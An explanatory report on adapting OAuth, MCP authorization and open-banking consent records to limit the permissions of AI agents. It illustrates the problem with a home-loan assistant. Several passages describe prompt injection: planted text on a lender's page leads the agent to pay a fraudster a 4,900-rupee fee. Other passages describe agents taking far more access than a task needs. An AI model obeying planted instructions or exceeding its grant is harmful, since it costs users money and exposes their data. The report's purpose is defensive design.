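# Consent manager frameworks as a template for AI agent permissions

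## Delegated permission and why AI agents need it

A consent framework is a set of technical standards and rules that lets a person give one company's software limited access to an account at another company, and take that access back. Websites that offer to import a calendar or contact list usually use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to another service without sharing a password. Several countries have set up open banking, under which banks share a customer's account data with approved companies when the customer asks. India's central bank licenses companies called Account Aggregators, which manage consent for sharing financial data but cannot read the data themselves. India's data protection law extends the idea to a wider class of intermediaries called consent managers.

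AI agents need the same kind of access. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf, such as calling a service or making a payment. An agent that plans a trip needs access to a calendar and a way to pay, and one that manages household finances needs bank statements. Consent frameworks are an obvious template for granting this access because they already define how software requests it, what a service checks and how a person revokes it. But their designers mostly built them for applications whose behaviour a programmer had fixed in advance.

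### The trouble with shared passwords

Without a consent framework, an application that wants a person's data asks for her password and logs in as her. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the specification for the current version of OAuth, opens with the problems this causes. The application has to store the password for later use, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than its job requires, and the person cannot limit it to some of her data or to a fixed period. She can cut off one application only by changing her password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. A break-in at any one of them exposes the password and all the data it protects.

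Hardt's list leaves out the effect on record-keeping. When an application signs in with a customer's username and password, the bank treats it as the customer. If the application opens five years of statements at two in the morning, the bank's log will show that she did. If something later goes wrong, the log will contain little beyond clues such as a network address to help the bank tell whether she or the application was responsible.

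About nine million Canadians still give their banking credentials to outside financial services, according to Canada Gazette's *Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations* (2026). This is called screen scraping, because the application logs in and copies what it finds on pages meant for the customer. Five of the country's six largest banks forbid customers to share passwords. Customers ignore the rule because they have had no other way to get the service, according to Policy Options (2026). A Canadian law of March 2026 provides an alternative and bans screen scraping, but the government will consult further before bringing the ban into force. In India, the government think tank NITI Aayog set out the thinking behind the Account Aggregators in a 2020 draft, *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture*. The draft lists password sharing, screen scraping, and terms and conditions that extract blanket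 consent among the practices to replace.

The habit has carried over to AI. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a report by the identity-software company Okta, says that 16% of employees in the company's survey share login credentials and passwords with AI tools.

### Who the parties are and what passes between them

Hardt illustrates the alternative with a woman who wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She controls the account, the photo site hosts it, and the printing service is the application requesting access to it. OAuth adds an authorization server, which obtains her approval and issues the credentials. The photo site may run this server itself.

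The printing service usually begins by sending her to the authorization server. She logs in there, so the printing service never sees her password, and she agrees to the request. The authorization server returns a code to the printing service, which exchanges it for an access token, a credential that allows specific kinds of access for a set time. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and sends the photographs if it is valid.

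Her approval is different from the permission it creates. An approval is the act of agreeing to a request, and it happens at one moment, usually with a person looking at a screen. A permission is the resulting machine-readable grant, which lasts beyond that moment and which a service can check. The photo site has to rely on the permission alone because it has no way to check what she intended when she clicked. OAuth allows the authorization server to issue a token narrower than what she approved, but it has no remedy for a careless approval. If she misread the screen and agreed to share every album, the permission is still valid and covers every album.

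In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson calls authentication, authorization and auditing the gold standard of security. Authentication establishes who made a request. Authorization determines who is trusted to do which operations on an object. Auditing records those decisions so that someone can later work out what happened and why. A shared password undermines all three, because the bank authenticates the wrong party, authorizes it to do whatever the customer could do, and writes the customer's name in the log.

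*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) turns the same division into a requirement for AI agents. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action. Delegation here means lending someone part of one's authority while the two parties remain distinct, so an agent that logs in with its user's password is impersonating the user.

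### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent that requests access to a calendar can be treated as one more application, and South and colleagues accept that in practice the mechanism need not differ much from the one calendar applications use now. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) judges that existing OAuth methods work well when a single organization controls the tools and the user is present while the agent works. Difficulties arise when several organizations control the tools or the agent works while the user is away.

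The printing service fetches and prints photographs because its programmers wrote it to do that, whereas an agent chooses its steps while it is running. The OpenID paper points out that clicking a button clearly shows what a user wants, but an agent may have to infer how far its authority extends from a forwarded e-mail thread, or from a scanned invoice with a spoken remark. Nobody can list in advance exactly which accounts and actions the job will require, so it is tempting to grant much more access than the job turns out to need.

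Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) go much further in *AI Identity*, concluding that no one can build identity systems for agents by extending those made for humans. They reason that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that proves what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The premise is right, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. Permissions are useful because they limit what the holder can do, even though they have never guaranteed good conduct: the printing service could always have kept copies of the photographs. Those limits matter more when the holder's actions are hard to predict.

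Agents may also act when the user is absent, sometimes hours or days after she gave the instruction. Ordinary applications do this too, and OAuth lets them renew access without asking her again. But a backup program repeats the same task every night, while an agent working overnight may face a choice that neither its user nor its maker foresaw. It then has to wait for her or proceed on an approval she gave with something less specific in mind.

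An agent comparing hotels or lenders also has to read web pages, documents and messages from strangers, some of whom would like to control it. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because the model receives its user's request and the stranger's text together and cannot reliably tell which to obey. The general weakness is older than language models. Lampson's list of vulnerabilities from the early 2000s includes careless or hostile parties "giving bad instructions to good but gullible programs". In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) asked for comment on controls against prompt injection as part of a possible project on the identity and authorization of AI agents.

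Telling an agent how to behave protects the user only as long as the agent complies. South and colleagues consider a user who pastes her card number into the conversation and asks the agent to buy a flight within a budget. Her protection then depends on the model following her instructions and on nobody tricking it, because the airline's website has no information about the budget. They would have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit. Putting the limit in a permission leaves enforcement to a party that has not read the stranger's web page, which could trick the agent.

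Many companies have not made this separation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), a survey the industry body produced with identity software vendor Aembit, found that 68% of organizations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a human's, and only 18% of respondents based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that, in the same survey, 43% of organizations relied on shared service accounts (logins that several programs use) and 31% let agents run under a human user's identity. Aembit has a commercial interest in these results, and respondents were judging their own employers, but Otsuka and colleagues cite figures consistent with these, including that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys.

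Nearly three-quarters of the alliance's respondents agreed that agents often get more access than they need. Lampson offers a plausible reason why this persists. People complain at once when too little access stops them working, but no one notices too much access until an audit or an attack.

The OpenID paper warns that agents that operate a web browser as a person would, by clicking and typing, bypass the controls that services attach to their programming interfaces. If the user has already logged in, the agent has the same access she does. This is a form of screen scraping in which the software can take actions as well as read data.

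### Narrow, revocable and auditable

This section examines the claim that AI agents should hold permissions that are narrow, revocable and auditable. These words come almost unchanged from the consent frameworks. The Indian draft calls for consent that is "granular, revocable, auditable", and *The design of a data governance system* (Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) repeats the three adjectives. Nobody is likely to object to them, which is a reason to define them precisely, and an invented case will help.

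A borrower in India thinks she is paying too much for her home loan. She asks her assistant, an AI agent, to find a cheaper one using her last six months of bank statements. The assistant may pay up to 5,000 rupees for a property valuation if a lender requires one. The company that runs the assistant, called the agent operator, is the party that can be held to rules or contracts. Her bank holds the account. She has never dealt with the lenders and valuers the assistant will find.

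If she gave the assistant her banking password, it could read every statement the bank keeps online and, unless the bank requires a second check, move her money. She wants to grant two much narrower permissions, one to read and one to pay.

A permission is *narrow* if it states which account, which data or action, how much and until when, if those limits fit the task, and if the service holding the account refuses everything outside them. The Indian draft's term "granular" covers the first part, because a person gives consent each time she shares data and the consent fixes how long access lasts. The refusal can be tested by having the assistant request something just outside its limits. If it can get a seventh month of statements when the limit is six, or pay 5,001 rupees when the limit is 5,000, the permission was not narrow, whatever the approval screen displayed. A permission to read "all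 account data" would not be narrow either, however strictly the service enforced it, because its limits are too loose.

The permission is *revocable* if she can end it without changing her password or affecting her other applications or the assistant's other permission, and if the service then refuses the next request. She can test this by withdrawing the permission to read, having the assistant try again, and timing how long the bank continues to answer. Revocation does not undo past actions. The assistant keeps any statements it has already copied, and withdrawing the permission to pay does not recover a fee already paid.

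Delegated permission is *auditable* if someone other than the agent operator can establish, for any action on the account, which agent performed it, under which permission, and who approved that permission. The Indian draft uses the word more narrowly, for machine-readable logs of the consent that people have given. An agent may make hundreds of requests under one consent, so the uses need recording as well. According to the OpenID paper, services today often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, and the solution is a credential that identifies the user and the agent separately. One test is whether an outsider can tell from the bank's log which of two payments the borrower made and which the assistant made.

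A permission can pass every one of these checks and still serve her badly. The Indian draft acknowledges that consent cannot be the only backstop. Suppose one lender's web page contains planted instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends a "valuation fee" of 4,900 rupees to a fraudster. If the permission's only limit is a total of 5,000 rupees, the bank has no grounds to refuse the payment. The log records the payment accurately, and she can revoke the permission as soon as she notices, but she has already lost the money.

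## OAuth scopes and access tokens

Suppose the borrower's bank accepts OAuth requests for statements and payments. Indian banks share statements through Account Aggregators instead, but OAuth is simpler, and the main standard for connecting agents to tools uses it. The bank runs an authorization server and an account service, which holds her statements and makes payments. The agent operator has already registered the assistant with the bank and received an identifier for it. The steps below are the authorization code flow from Hardt's specification, with one later addition.

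1. *The request.* The assistant opens her browser at the bank's authorization server. The link includes the assistant's identifier, the access it wants, the address to which the bank should return her, and a scrambled version (a hash) of a secret that the assistant has just generated.
2. *The approval screen.* The bank asks her to log in, shows her which application wants what access, and lets her agree or refuse.
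3. *The code.* If she agrees, the bank sends her browser back to the operator's address with a short-lived code attached.
4. *The token.* The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server together with the original secret. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from the first step, and returns an access token if they match.
5. *The call.* The assistant attaches the token to every request it makes to the account service.
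6. *The check.* The account service confirms that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that it covers the request. It then answers or refuses.

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), a later addition to OAuth, protects the authorization code with a secret. The code travels through the browser, where other software might copy it, but software that copies it cannot exchange it for an access token without the secret.

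Each party has only part of the information. The authorization server has a record of who the borrower is, which application asked and what she agreed to, but the request has no standard place for her reasons. The assistant can receive a token without receiving her name, which OpenID Connect, a companion standard for logging in, supplies in a separate ID token. The account service can check which operations the token permits on the account, but not whether the assistant is requesting the statements to compare loans or because of instructions on a stranger's web page.

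Some tokens are random strings that the service looks up, and others are signed records that it can read directly. Either way, a token represents a set of permitted operations and a lifetime. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) gives a sample response in which the access token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token. The application can trade the refresh token for new access tokens without involving the person again, so its access can last longer than an hour.

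### What a scope can express

A scope is a short label whose meaning the service decides. The borrower's two permissions might look like this:

```
statements.read payments.create
```

This is much better than giving the assistant her password. The account service would refuse to change her address or close her account, because neither label covers those operations. But the labels contain nothing about six months, 5,000 rupees or a valuation. A scope names a class of operations, and the token permits all of them. The assistant could read ten years of statements and pay anyone any sum the bank allows her to pay. Similarly, a scope for sending mail covers every message to every recipient, so the mail service cannot distinguish a question to a lender from a message forwarding her statements to a thief.

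The bank could define finer scopes, such as one for six months of statements and another for payments up to 5,000 rupees. This works when there are only a few options, but nobody can list every possible amount and payee in advance. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a house with hundreds of connected devices, where the owner would face an approval screen listing thousands of scopes. The paper is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth.

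Scopes also can't limit how much an agent does. In one of the draft's hypothetical cases, a man lets a research agent use his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of them, and the company that runs the database mistakes the traffic for an attack and locks his account. A scope could allow the agent to download papers, but it could not limit the agent to 100 an hour. The company could set such a limit for all agents, but then the company would choose the limit instead of the user.

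### Rich Authorization Requests

Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote their extension to OAuth for cases like the payment. It adds a field called `authorization_details`, in which the application describes the access it wants as structured data. The home-loan request could become:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "account_information",
    "actions": ["read_transactions"],
    "identifier": "savings-account-1",
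    "fromDate": "2026-06-01",
    "toDate": "2026-11-30"
  },
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "maxTotal": {"currency": "INR", "amount": "5000.00"}
  }
]
```

The approval screen can now show her the account, the dates and the maximum, and the bank can refuse a seventh month of statements or a payment of 5,001 rupees. The two permissions should be kept in separate objects because an object covers every combination of the values it lists. An object that lists reading and writing along with contacts and photos covers all four combinations, including writing to contacts. An application that wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

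The assistant can also request a token that covers less than she approved. It could browse lenders' websites with a token that only lets it read statements, and obtain the payment token when a lender asks for a valuation. Instructions planted on a lender's page could not make it pay with the first token. This works only if ordinary program code controls when the assistant requests the payment token. If the AI model can request it at will, the planted instructions can make it do so.

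The standard requires only the `type` field and offers a few common optional ones, including `actions` and `identifier`. The names `fromDate`, `toDate` and `maxTotal` are invented for this example and would work only at a bank that had already defined them. An authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field. This is a good rule because a server that ignored an unknown field might silently drop the spending limit. It also means that a request written for one bank will fail at another that uses a different name for the limit.

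For a conventional application, a programmer reads each bank's documentation and writes the request once, but an agent that finds a lender while it is running has no request written in advance. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that services publish descriptions of their request types for software to look up, and return a standard error when a request has too little detail. This would help an agent write a valid request, but two banks could still mean different things by a maximum, with one applying it to each payment and the other to all payments together.

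There is also no general way to compare two of these requests. Write permission includes read permission at some services but may not at others, so each service needs its own code to check whether a new request goes beyond an earlier approval.

The payment object also has no payee, because the assistant has not yet found a valuer for the borrower to name. Chen and colleagues regard this as the extension's main limitation for agents, because it provides a structure for the details but assumes that the application knows them when it makes a request. They suggest letting a person approve bounds first, such as 100 dollars for picnic supplies within ten miles. The agent would later submit a specific request, and the authorization server would check it against those bounds. Under that scheme, the assistant would submit a valuer's name and fee, and the bank would compare the fee with the 5,000 rupees.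 The bank would still not know whether the payee values property.

### Tying a token to one service and one holder

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning that a service accepts it from anyone who presents it. Agents connect to many services, some of them unfamiliar, so a token has many chances to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

One remedy is to limit each token to a single service. The application names the service in its request, using the Resource Indicators extension, and the authorization server marks the token for that service. Suppose the bank's authorization server also issues tokens for a partner's rewards shop. If the same token worked for both services, a dishonest shop could use the token the assistant sent it to read the borrower's statements. With the limit in place, the account service will refuse a token marked for the shop.

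Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to a cryptographic key. The application signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against a key recorded with the token. Someone who copies the token from a log file cannot produce the signatures. The method suits an application that keeps one key for a long time. As Chen and colleagues point out, it becomes cumbersome when an agent starts short-lived helper agents, since each helper needs its own key and a new matching token. DPoP also protects only against theft. If an agent follows planted instructions to make a fraudulent payment, it still has its key, so its signature on the request will be valid.

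### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, is the most common way to connect agents to tools. A service offers an MCP server, which lists operations an agent can call, such as searching a mailbox or creating an invoice. The agent's software connects to it as an MCP client. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but Anthropic's directory also lists over 950 MCP servers.

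The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no rules on authorization. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) records that an OAuth-based framework was added in March 2025. The maintainers have revised the framework three times since. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) warns that servers from the first year probably still reflect the older assumptions, but does not give a count of such servers.

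Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026 version) treats an MCP server as an ordinary OAuth service and the agent's software as an ordinary OAuth application. It builds on IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft that will replace Hardt's specification, and requires PKCE. Most of what it adds is for software that has never connected to the service before.

The client starts by calling the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document that names the authorization server to use. The client looks up that server's details, identifies itself and opens the user's browser, and from there the flow is much as the borrower's bank would run it. The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, and the MCP server must reject any token meant for another service. Before redeeming the code, the client also compares any authorization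 server name in the reply with the one it recorded at the start. This defends against a hostile authorization server that tries to collect codes issued by an honest one.

Identifying clients was harder to arrange. The operator in the home-loan example registered with the bank in advance, which is impractical for an agent that may encounter a new server every day. MCP at first relied on automatic registration, which let any client sign itself up. South, in the OpenID Foundation white paper, objected that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients. The July version discourages automatic registration in favour of using a web address as the client's identifier. The operator publishes the application's name and return address there for the authorization server to read, which ties the client to whoever controls the web address. Chen and colleagues note that the published details describe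 an application and have no standard place for facts about an agent, such as how much autonomy it has.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from forwarding a client's token to another service. If the server needs data from another service, it must get a separate token for that service. Without this rule, servers could pass one token through a series of services whose names the user never saw.

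These are strong protections against stolen and misdirected tokens, but the specification is weaker at keeping permissions narrow. Under the specification, a client requests whatever scopes the server's refusal listed, or every scope in the server's published list if the refusal listed none. The maintainers intend that list to be minimal, but if a server's developer lists every scope, clients will request them all. In both cases, the server's developer determines what the agent requests, regardless of the user's task. The specification's list of standards also omits Rich Authorization Requests, so the core protocol has no agreed way to express the borrower's six months or her 5,000 rupees.

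Authorization is also optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's computer skip the authorization flow and take their credentials from the computer's settings.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, observes that the July changes introduced no fundamentally new authorization concepts. This is good security engineering, because developers have tested these methods for years on other software. But it also means that MCP inherited the limits of scopes.

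### Asking for more access midway

An agent can start with a few scopes and request more as it needs them. When a valid token lacks a required scope, an MCP server should return an error that names the scopes required. The client then requests a broader token from the authorization server, which usually shows the user another approval screen. Once it has the new token, the client tries again. The assistant could begin with only `statements.read` and request `payments.create` only if a lender required a valuation.

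In the new request, clients that follow the Model Context Protocol combine the newly required scopes with all those they requested before, so that they do not lose access they still need. But this means that access accumulates. After the assistant has paid the valuer, its next token will still allow payments unless the operator has dropped that scope.

The second approval may also come long after the instruction. Chen and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday she sees a request to let the assistant book parks and write to her calendar. The request doesn't mention the picnic, so she might reasonably take it for fraud. She would like to know which park the assistant chose and what it costs, but she can only grant or deny the request. OAuth has no standard field for the reason behind a request. Adding one would help only if she could trust its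 contents, since an agent under a stranger's influence could write a plausible reason. The draft therefore calls for context that the authorization server can verify, which would require recording her instruction on Monday, when she gave it.

MCP partly addresses her questions. In the July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can interrupt an operation to request confirmation or a missing detail, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. A booking service could use this to show her the park and the price. But the answers reach the service through the agent's software, so the service relies on the agent operator to have asked a person.

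Neither mechanism helps when the agent already has enough access. If the assistant holds `payments.create`, it can pay the 4,900-rupee "valuation fee" to a fraudster without triggering an error or a new consent screen. Chen and colleagues call this silent execution, and it can make a broad approval given early more dangerous than a confusing one given later.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

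An access token belongs to the application that obtained it, and one application may run thousands of agents. OAuth has no standard field that marks a request as coming from an agent, so service operators have to guess from signs such as unusual traffic, as the operators of the database of academic papers did.

South and colleagues propose to fill the gap with three linked tokens. The first is the existing ID token from OpenID Connect, which describes the user. The second, an agent-ID token, contains at least a unique identifier for the agent and can include its abilities and known limitations. The third, a delegation token, states that this user has authorized this agent. It refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It also states the limits of the agent's authority and when that authority expires, and it can give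 an address where the service should report what the agent does.

To set this up, the borrower would log in to an identity provider, register her assistant there and sign a delegation token. The bank would check all three tokens before answering. It could then tell from its log that the assistant made a payment on her behalf, which it might not be able to tell from a log of bearer tokens issued to the operator's application.

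Describing the agent's limitations can also help a service compensate for them. In an example from the paper, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have requested human review of the video.

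The proposal is a design with no reported trial. The user's signature is the difficult part because few bank customers manage signing keys. A phone maker or an identity provider would probably hold the key for them, and the signature would then be only as reliable as that company's approval screen. The description of the agent is also a claim by its issuer. A bank can verify who signed the claim that an agent reads only text, but the signature does not prove that the claim is true.

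A more recent draft, IETF's *AI-Auth* (July 2026), instead treats an agent as a workload (a running program) that needs its own identifier and credentials. This approach is easier to adopt because companies already issue credentials to their programs. It identifies which software is calling, but leaves other parts of the system to link the call to a particular person's approval.

### Where OAuth suffices and where it falls short

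A company assistant that searches the company's files while an employee waits meets both conditions that South set in the October 2025 white paper, because one organization is in control and the user is present. The company's authorization server can identify the employee and the files, and an administrator can set the rules for everyone. Anthropic's business customers can already do this with MCP. An administrator authorizes a connection once, and employees get access based on their groups.

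The paper also describes OAuth as handling the case where a consumer connects an AI tool to her own account. The borrower would fit this case if she sat at her computer and asked for a summary of her statements, but not when the assistant works overnight and deals with lenders and valuers that have no connection with her bank.

Besides absent users and multiple organizations, the paper lists high autonomy and agents that serve several people at once as difficulties. For example, an agent in a team's chat channel may serve both a manager who can see salary files and a trainee who cannot. An OAuth token represents one person's approval, and the paper reports finding no popular protocol for an agent shared by a whole team.

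Ten months later, MCP's maintainers described much the same boundary. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that the protocol's authorization assumes a person is approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are cloud agents working for absent users. They want a standard identity for such agents to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens. They still listed DPoP as work to finish.

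Chen and colleagues derive requirements from these difficulties. Their draft, written by staff at China Mobile, Huawei and China's internet registry CNNIC, has not been endorsed by the IETF. It relies on hypothetical cases and does not measure how often the problems occur. Its main requirements compare with current OAuth as follows.

| What an agent's user or a service needs | What OAuth offers now | What is missing |
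|---|---|---|
| An approval screen that explains the request | The application's name and the access it wants | A verifiable link to the user's original instruction |
| Limits set in advance that still apply later | Structured details fixed at the time of the request | A standard way to check a later action against earlier limits |
| Fresh approval of a serious or irreversible action | Another round of the authorization flow | Proof that the user agreed to this amount and this payee |
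| A way to tell the agent from its user | An identifier for the application | A standard marker for agents |
| Authority that passes through several agents | A token that is valid for its immediate holder | A delegation chain that the last service can verify |
| An end to one task, or to all access at once | Revocation of one token at a time | Revocation by task, person or application |
| Dealings between organizations that have never met | Trust that they arranged beforehand | A way to verify a stranger's authority on first contact |

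OAuth does not have to meet all of these alone. The draft treats working out what the user wants as the agent's job, and a bank could already enforce many limits with Rich Authorization Requests if it defined suitable fields. The missing proof of approval is harder to supply within OAuth. If the borrower disputes the 4,900-rupee payment, the bank can produce a token showing that the assistant had authority to make payments, but not that she agreed to pay that fee to that recipient.

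## Consent records in open banking

UK open banking uses OAuth for the login, authorization code and access token, but the application must first lodge a structured consent record with the bank. The customer approves that record, the bank ties the token to it, and later requests must stay within it. If a borrower disputed access to her statements, the bank could produce the record she approved as well as the token. This section covers reading account data. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the UK standards, publishes separate rules for payments, including recurring ones.

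### From request to token

Suppose the borrower banks in Britain and the agent operator has permission from the regulator to read account data there. Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Profile* sets out these steps:

1. *The agreement.* The borrower agrees with the operator what data it may read. Her bank does not yet know about this.
2. *The lodged consent.* The operator connects to the bank with its own credentials and creates a consent record. The bank stores the record, marks it as awaiting authorisation and returns an identifier for it.
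3. *The handover.* The operator sends her browser to the bank with the identifier. Alternatively, the bank can ask for her approval on a separate device, such as her phone.
4. *The approval.* The bank asks her to log in, shows her the record and has her choose which accounts it covers. She must accept or reject everything else in the record as a whole.
5. *The token.* The bank marks the record as authorised and issues an access token for it, using the code exchange described earlier.
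6. *The call.* The operator fetches the list of accounts she chose, then their transactions. The bank must refuse requests for data that the record does not cover.

For the home-loan task, the main part of the record might be:

```json
{
  "Permissions": [
    "ReadAccountsBasic",
    "ReadTransactionsDetail",
    "ReadTransactionsCredits",
    "ReadTransactionsDebits"
  ],
  "ExpirationDateTime": "2026-12-31T00:00:00+00:00",
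  "TransactionFromDateTime": "2026-06-01T00:00:00+00:00",
  "TransactionToDateTime": "2026-11-30T23:59:59+00:00"
}
```

The OAuth scope in this system is just `accounts`, which is as coarse as `statements.read`, so the consent record supplies the limits. Unlike the invented fields in the earlier Rich Authorization Requests example, the record's fields mean the same thing at every bank that follows the UK standard, so an operator can write the request once. The operator sends the details straight to the bank, so the user's browser carries only the identifier.

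Open Banking treats the lodged record as the operator's claim that the customer has agreed, which the bank then verifies with her. The bank may not edit the claim, which prevents it from reducing a competitor's access, but nobody else can reduce an excessive request either. If the assistant asks for two years of transactions when six months would do, the customer can only refuse and have the operator lodge a new record.

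Under the same rule, access doesn't accumulate the way it does in MCP. A customer can have several consents with one company at once, each with its own data and dates. If the assistant later needs the customer's direct debits, the operator can lodge a separate consent for them with an earlier expiry date than the first.

### Permission codes and data clusters

Each entry under `Permissions` is a code from a fixed list that covers balances, direct debits, saved payees, scheduled payments and statements, among others. Many codes come in a basic and a detailed version. `ReadTransactionsBasic`, for example, leaves out the description of each transaction, the merchant, the running balance and the other party's account. The standard separates these fields because they can reveal information about people who never agreed to share anything, such as a friend who repaid a loan.

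The borrower's assistant probably needs the detailed version, since a lender will want to know which payments are salary and which are rent. It also needs the codes for both credits and debits. A bank must reject a record that requests transactions but includes neither code. No code covers salary alone, so the narrowest request that serves her purpose still covers every payment she made in those six months, including any to a doctor or a political party.

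Customers are unlikely to understand these codes, so the UK guidelines group them into data clusters with plain-language names. One cluster, for regular payments, includes direct debits and standing orders. OBIE, as Open Banking Limited was formerly known, tells applications and banks to describe data in the same wording, which it chose after customer research. They should show the clusters first and let the customer expand each one to see the individual permissions.

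A shared vocabulary like this would help with agents, because the borrower would see the same words whichever assistant she used. It works in open banking because bank accounts resemble one another. MCP servers have no equivalent vocabulary, so someone would have to write one for each kind of service.

The limits can also mislead software that does not account for them. According to Open Banking, a gap in the transactions does not mean the account was inactive, because the customer may not have consented to share that period or the bank may not supply it. An assistant that overlooked this could wrongly tell a lender that the borrower had no income before June. Banks can guard against this mistake by returning the dates of the first and last transactions available, but the standard does not require it.

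### Expiry and reconfirmation

The record separates the period the data covers from the period during which the operator may fetch it. In the example, the assistant can read transactions from June to November, until the end of December. Without an end date for the transactions, it would also receive new ones as they occurred.

All these dates are optional. A consent with no expiry date can last indefinitely, and a bank must not add a date, because that would change what the customer agreed to. The operator therefore decides whether to propose an expiry date. For an agent with one task, a consent that expires after a few weeks would be much safer than an open-ended one.

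Regulators originally required UK customers to log in at the bank again every 90 days to keep an application connected. In 2022 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replaced this login with a requirement that the application ask customers every 90 days to reconfirm their consent. The EU kept the login at the bank but lengthened the interval to 180 days from July 2023.

The UK change spared people many repeated logins, but it also made the company that benefits from continued access responsible for asking customers to reconfirm consent. With a budgeting app, the customer at least sees the request herself, while an AI agent might answer it for her. Reconfirmation every 90 days is also a weak substitute for an expiry date that fits the task, since a home-loan search may end after two weeks.

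### The five statements

Before sending a customer to the bank, an application should explain what it is asking for. Open Banking's *Consent* (2026) divides the explanation into five statements:

| Statement | What the application should tell the customer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Why it needs the data |
| Benefit | What she will get in return |
| Data | What she is sharing |
| Duration | How long access will last unless she ends it sooner |
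| Agreement | A question asking whether she agrees to these terms |

The guidance provides sample sentences for stating the purpose. A consumer lender would say that it needs to "analyse your income, spending and saving patterns". The sample for an automatic overdraft service uses the same words. These sentences describe a type of business, which is adequate for an application that does one thing. But a borrower would learn little from them about an assistant that compares home loans today and may plan her taxes next month.

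An AI agent could write a much better purpose statement, such as "to compare home loans from lenders in your area, using transactions from June to November". But the consent record has fields for permissions and dates, and none for purpose. The bank shows the customer the data and the dates, and it cannot refuse a later request on the grounds that the agent has moved on to another task. Only the agent's operator has the stated purpose, so the customer depends on the operator to keep to it.

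### Ending access from either side

UK customers can see and end access through the application's consent dashboard or the bank's access dashboard. Both describe the data and show when access began and when it will expire. The application's dashboard should also state the purpose, the period covered by the requested transactions and whether anyone else will receive the information. OBIE requires banks to make the button for cancelling access as prominent as the one for viewing it.

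If the borrower cancels with the operator, the operator must stop using the bank's interface at once. It must also delete the consent at the bank as soon as practicable, before confirming the cancellation to her. If she cancels at the bank, the bank disables the token and changes the record's status. The bank should advise her to contact the operator, since she may lose a service she still wants.

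The bank's dashboard is the more important safeguard for AI agents because it does not depend on the agent or its operator. An agent following planted instructions cannot keep the connection open once the bank has closed it. However, the agent can ask the customer to reopen it, because the standard lets an application request new approval for the same consent record after a cancellation at the bank, if the record has not expired.

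The guidelines also cover agents in the older sense of people or companies that act for an authorised provider. When a customer deals with such an agent, the dashboards should make clear which authorised company it represents, for instance by listing both names. This rule would suit AI agents well, because a borrower with three assistants could see which one was reading her account and which company was responsible for that assistant. But the bank would need to receive the assistant's name, and the consent record has no field for that either.

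### Registration and the assistant without it

Much of the safety of open banking comes from restricting who can lodge a consent. A company that wants to read account data in the UK must register with the FCA or obtain its authorisation, and it must carry insurance against claims over unauthorised access. According to Santander's developer page *Open Banking Account Information*, only approved or authorised providers can use the bank's interface. The bank and the provider also identify themselves to each other with digital certificates whenever they connect.

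When the bank receives a request, it knows that the request comes from a named company with legal duties. If that company misuses data, the regulator can fine it or remove it from the register. The consent record alone could not provide this protection, because the bank cannot see what happens to the statements after it shares them.

Registration reveals less about how the software behaves. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), which sets open banking standards for the US and Canada, gives an example in *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026). A company that categorises expenses replaces its nightly scripts with an AI agent, which decides which accounts and dates to query. The agent uses the company's existing credentials, so the bank sees no difference. In another example, an agent with valid access fetches a customer's full transaction history every five minutes instead of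 once a day. Each request is within the agent's permission, so a bank that checks requests one at a time may miss the pattern.

In both cases, the bank can still contact a company. A general assistant running on the customer's own computer may have no registration, no contract with the bank and no certificate. Such an assistant cannot lodge a consent, so it has to log in with the customer's password. FDX notes that there may then be no organisation to hold responsible if the agent exceeds its instructions. The bank may also be unable to distinguish an assistant the customer chose from a thief's program. If it blocks all such software, it also cuts off customers who are using their own accounts through an assistant they chose.

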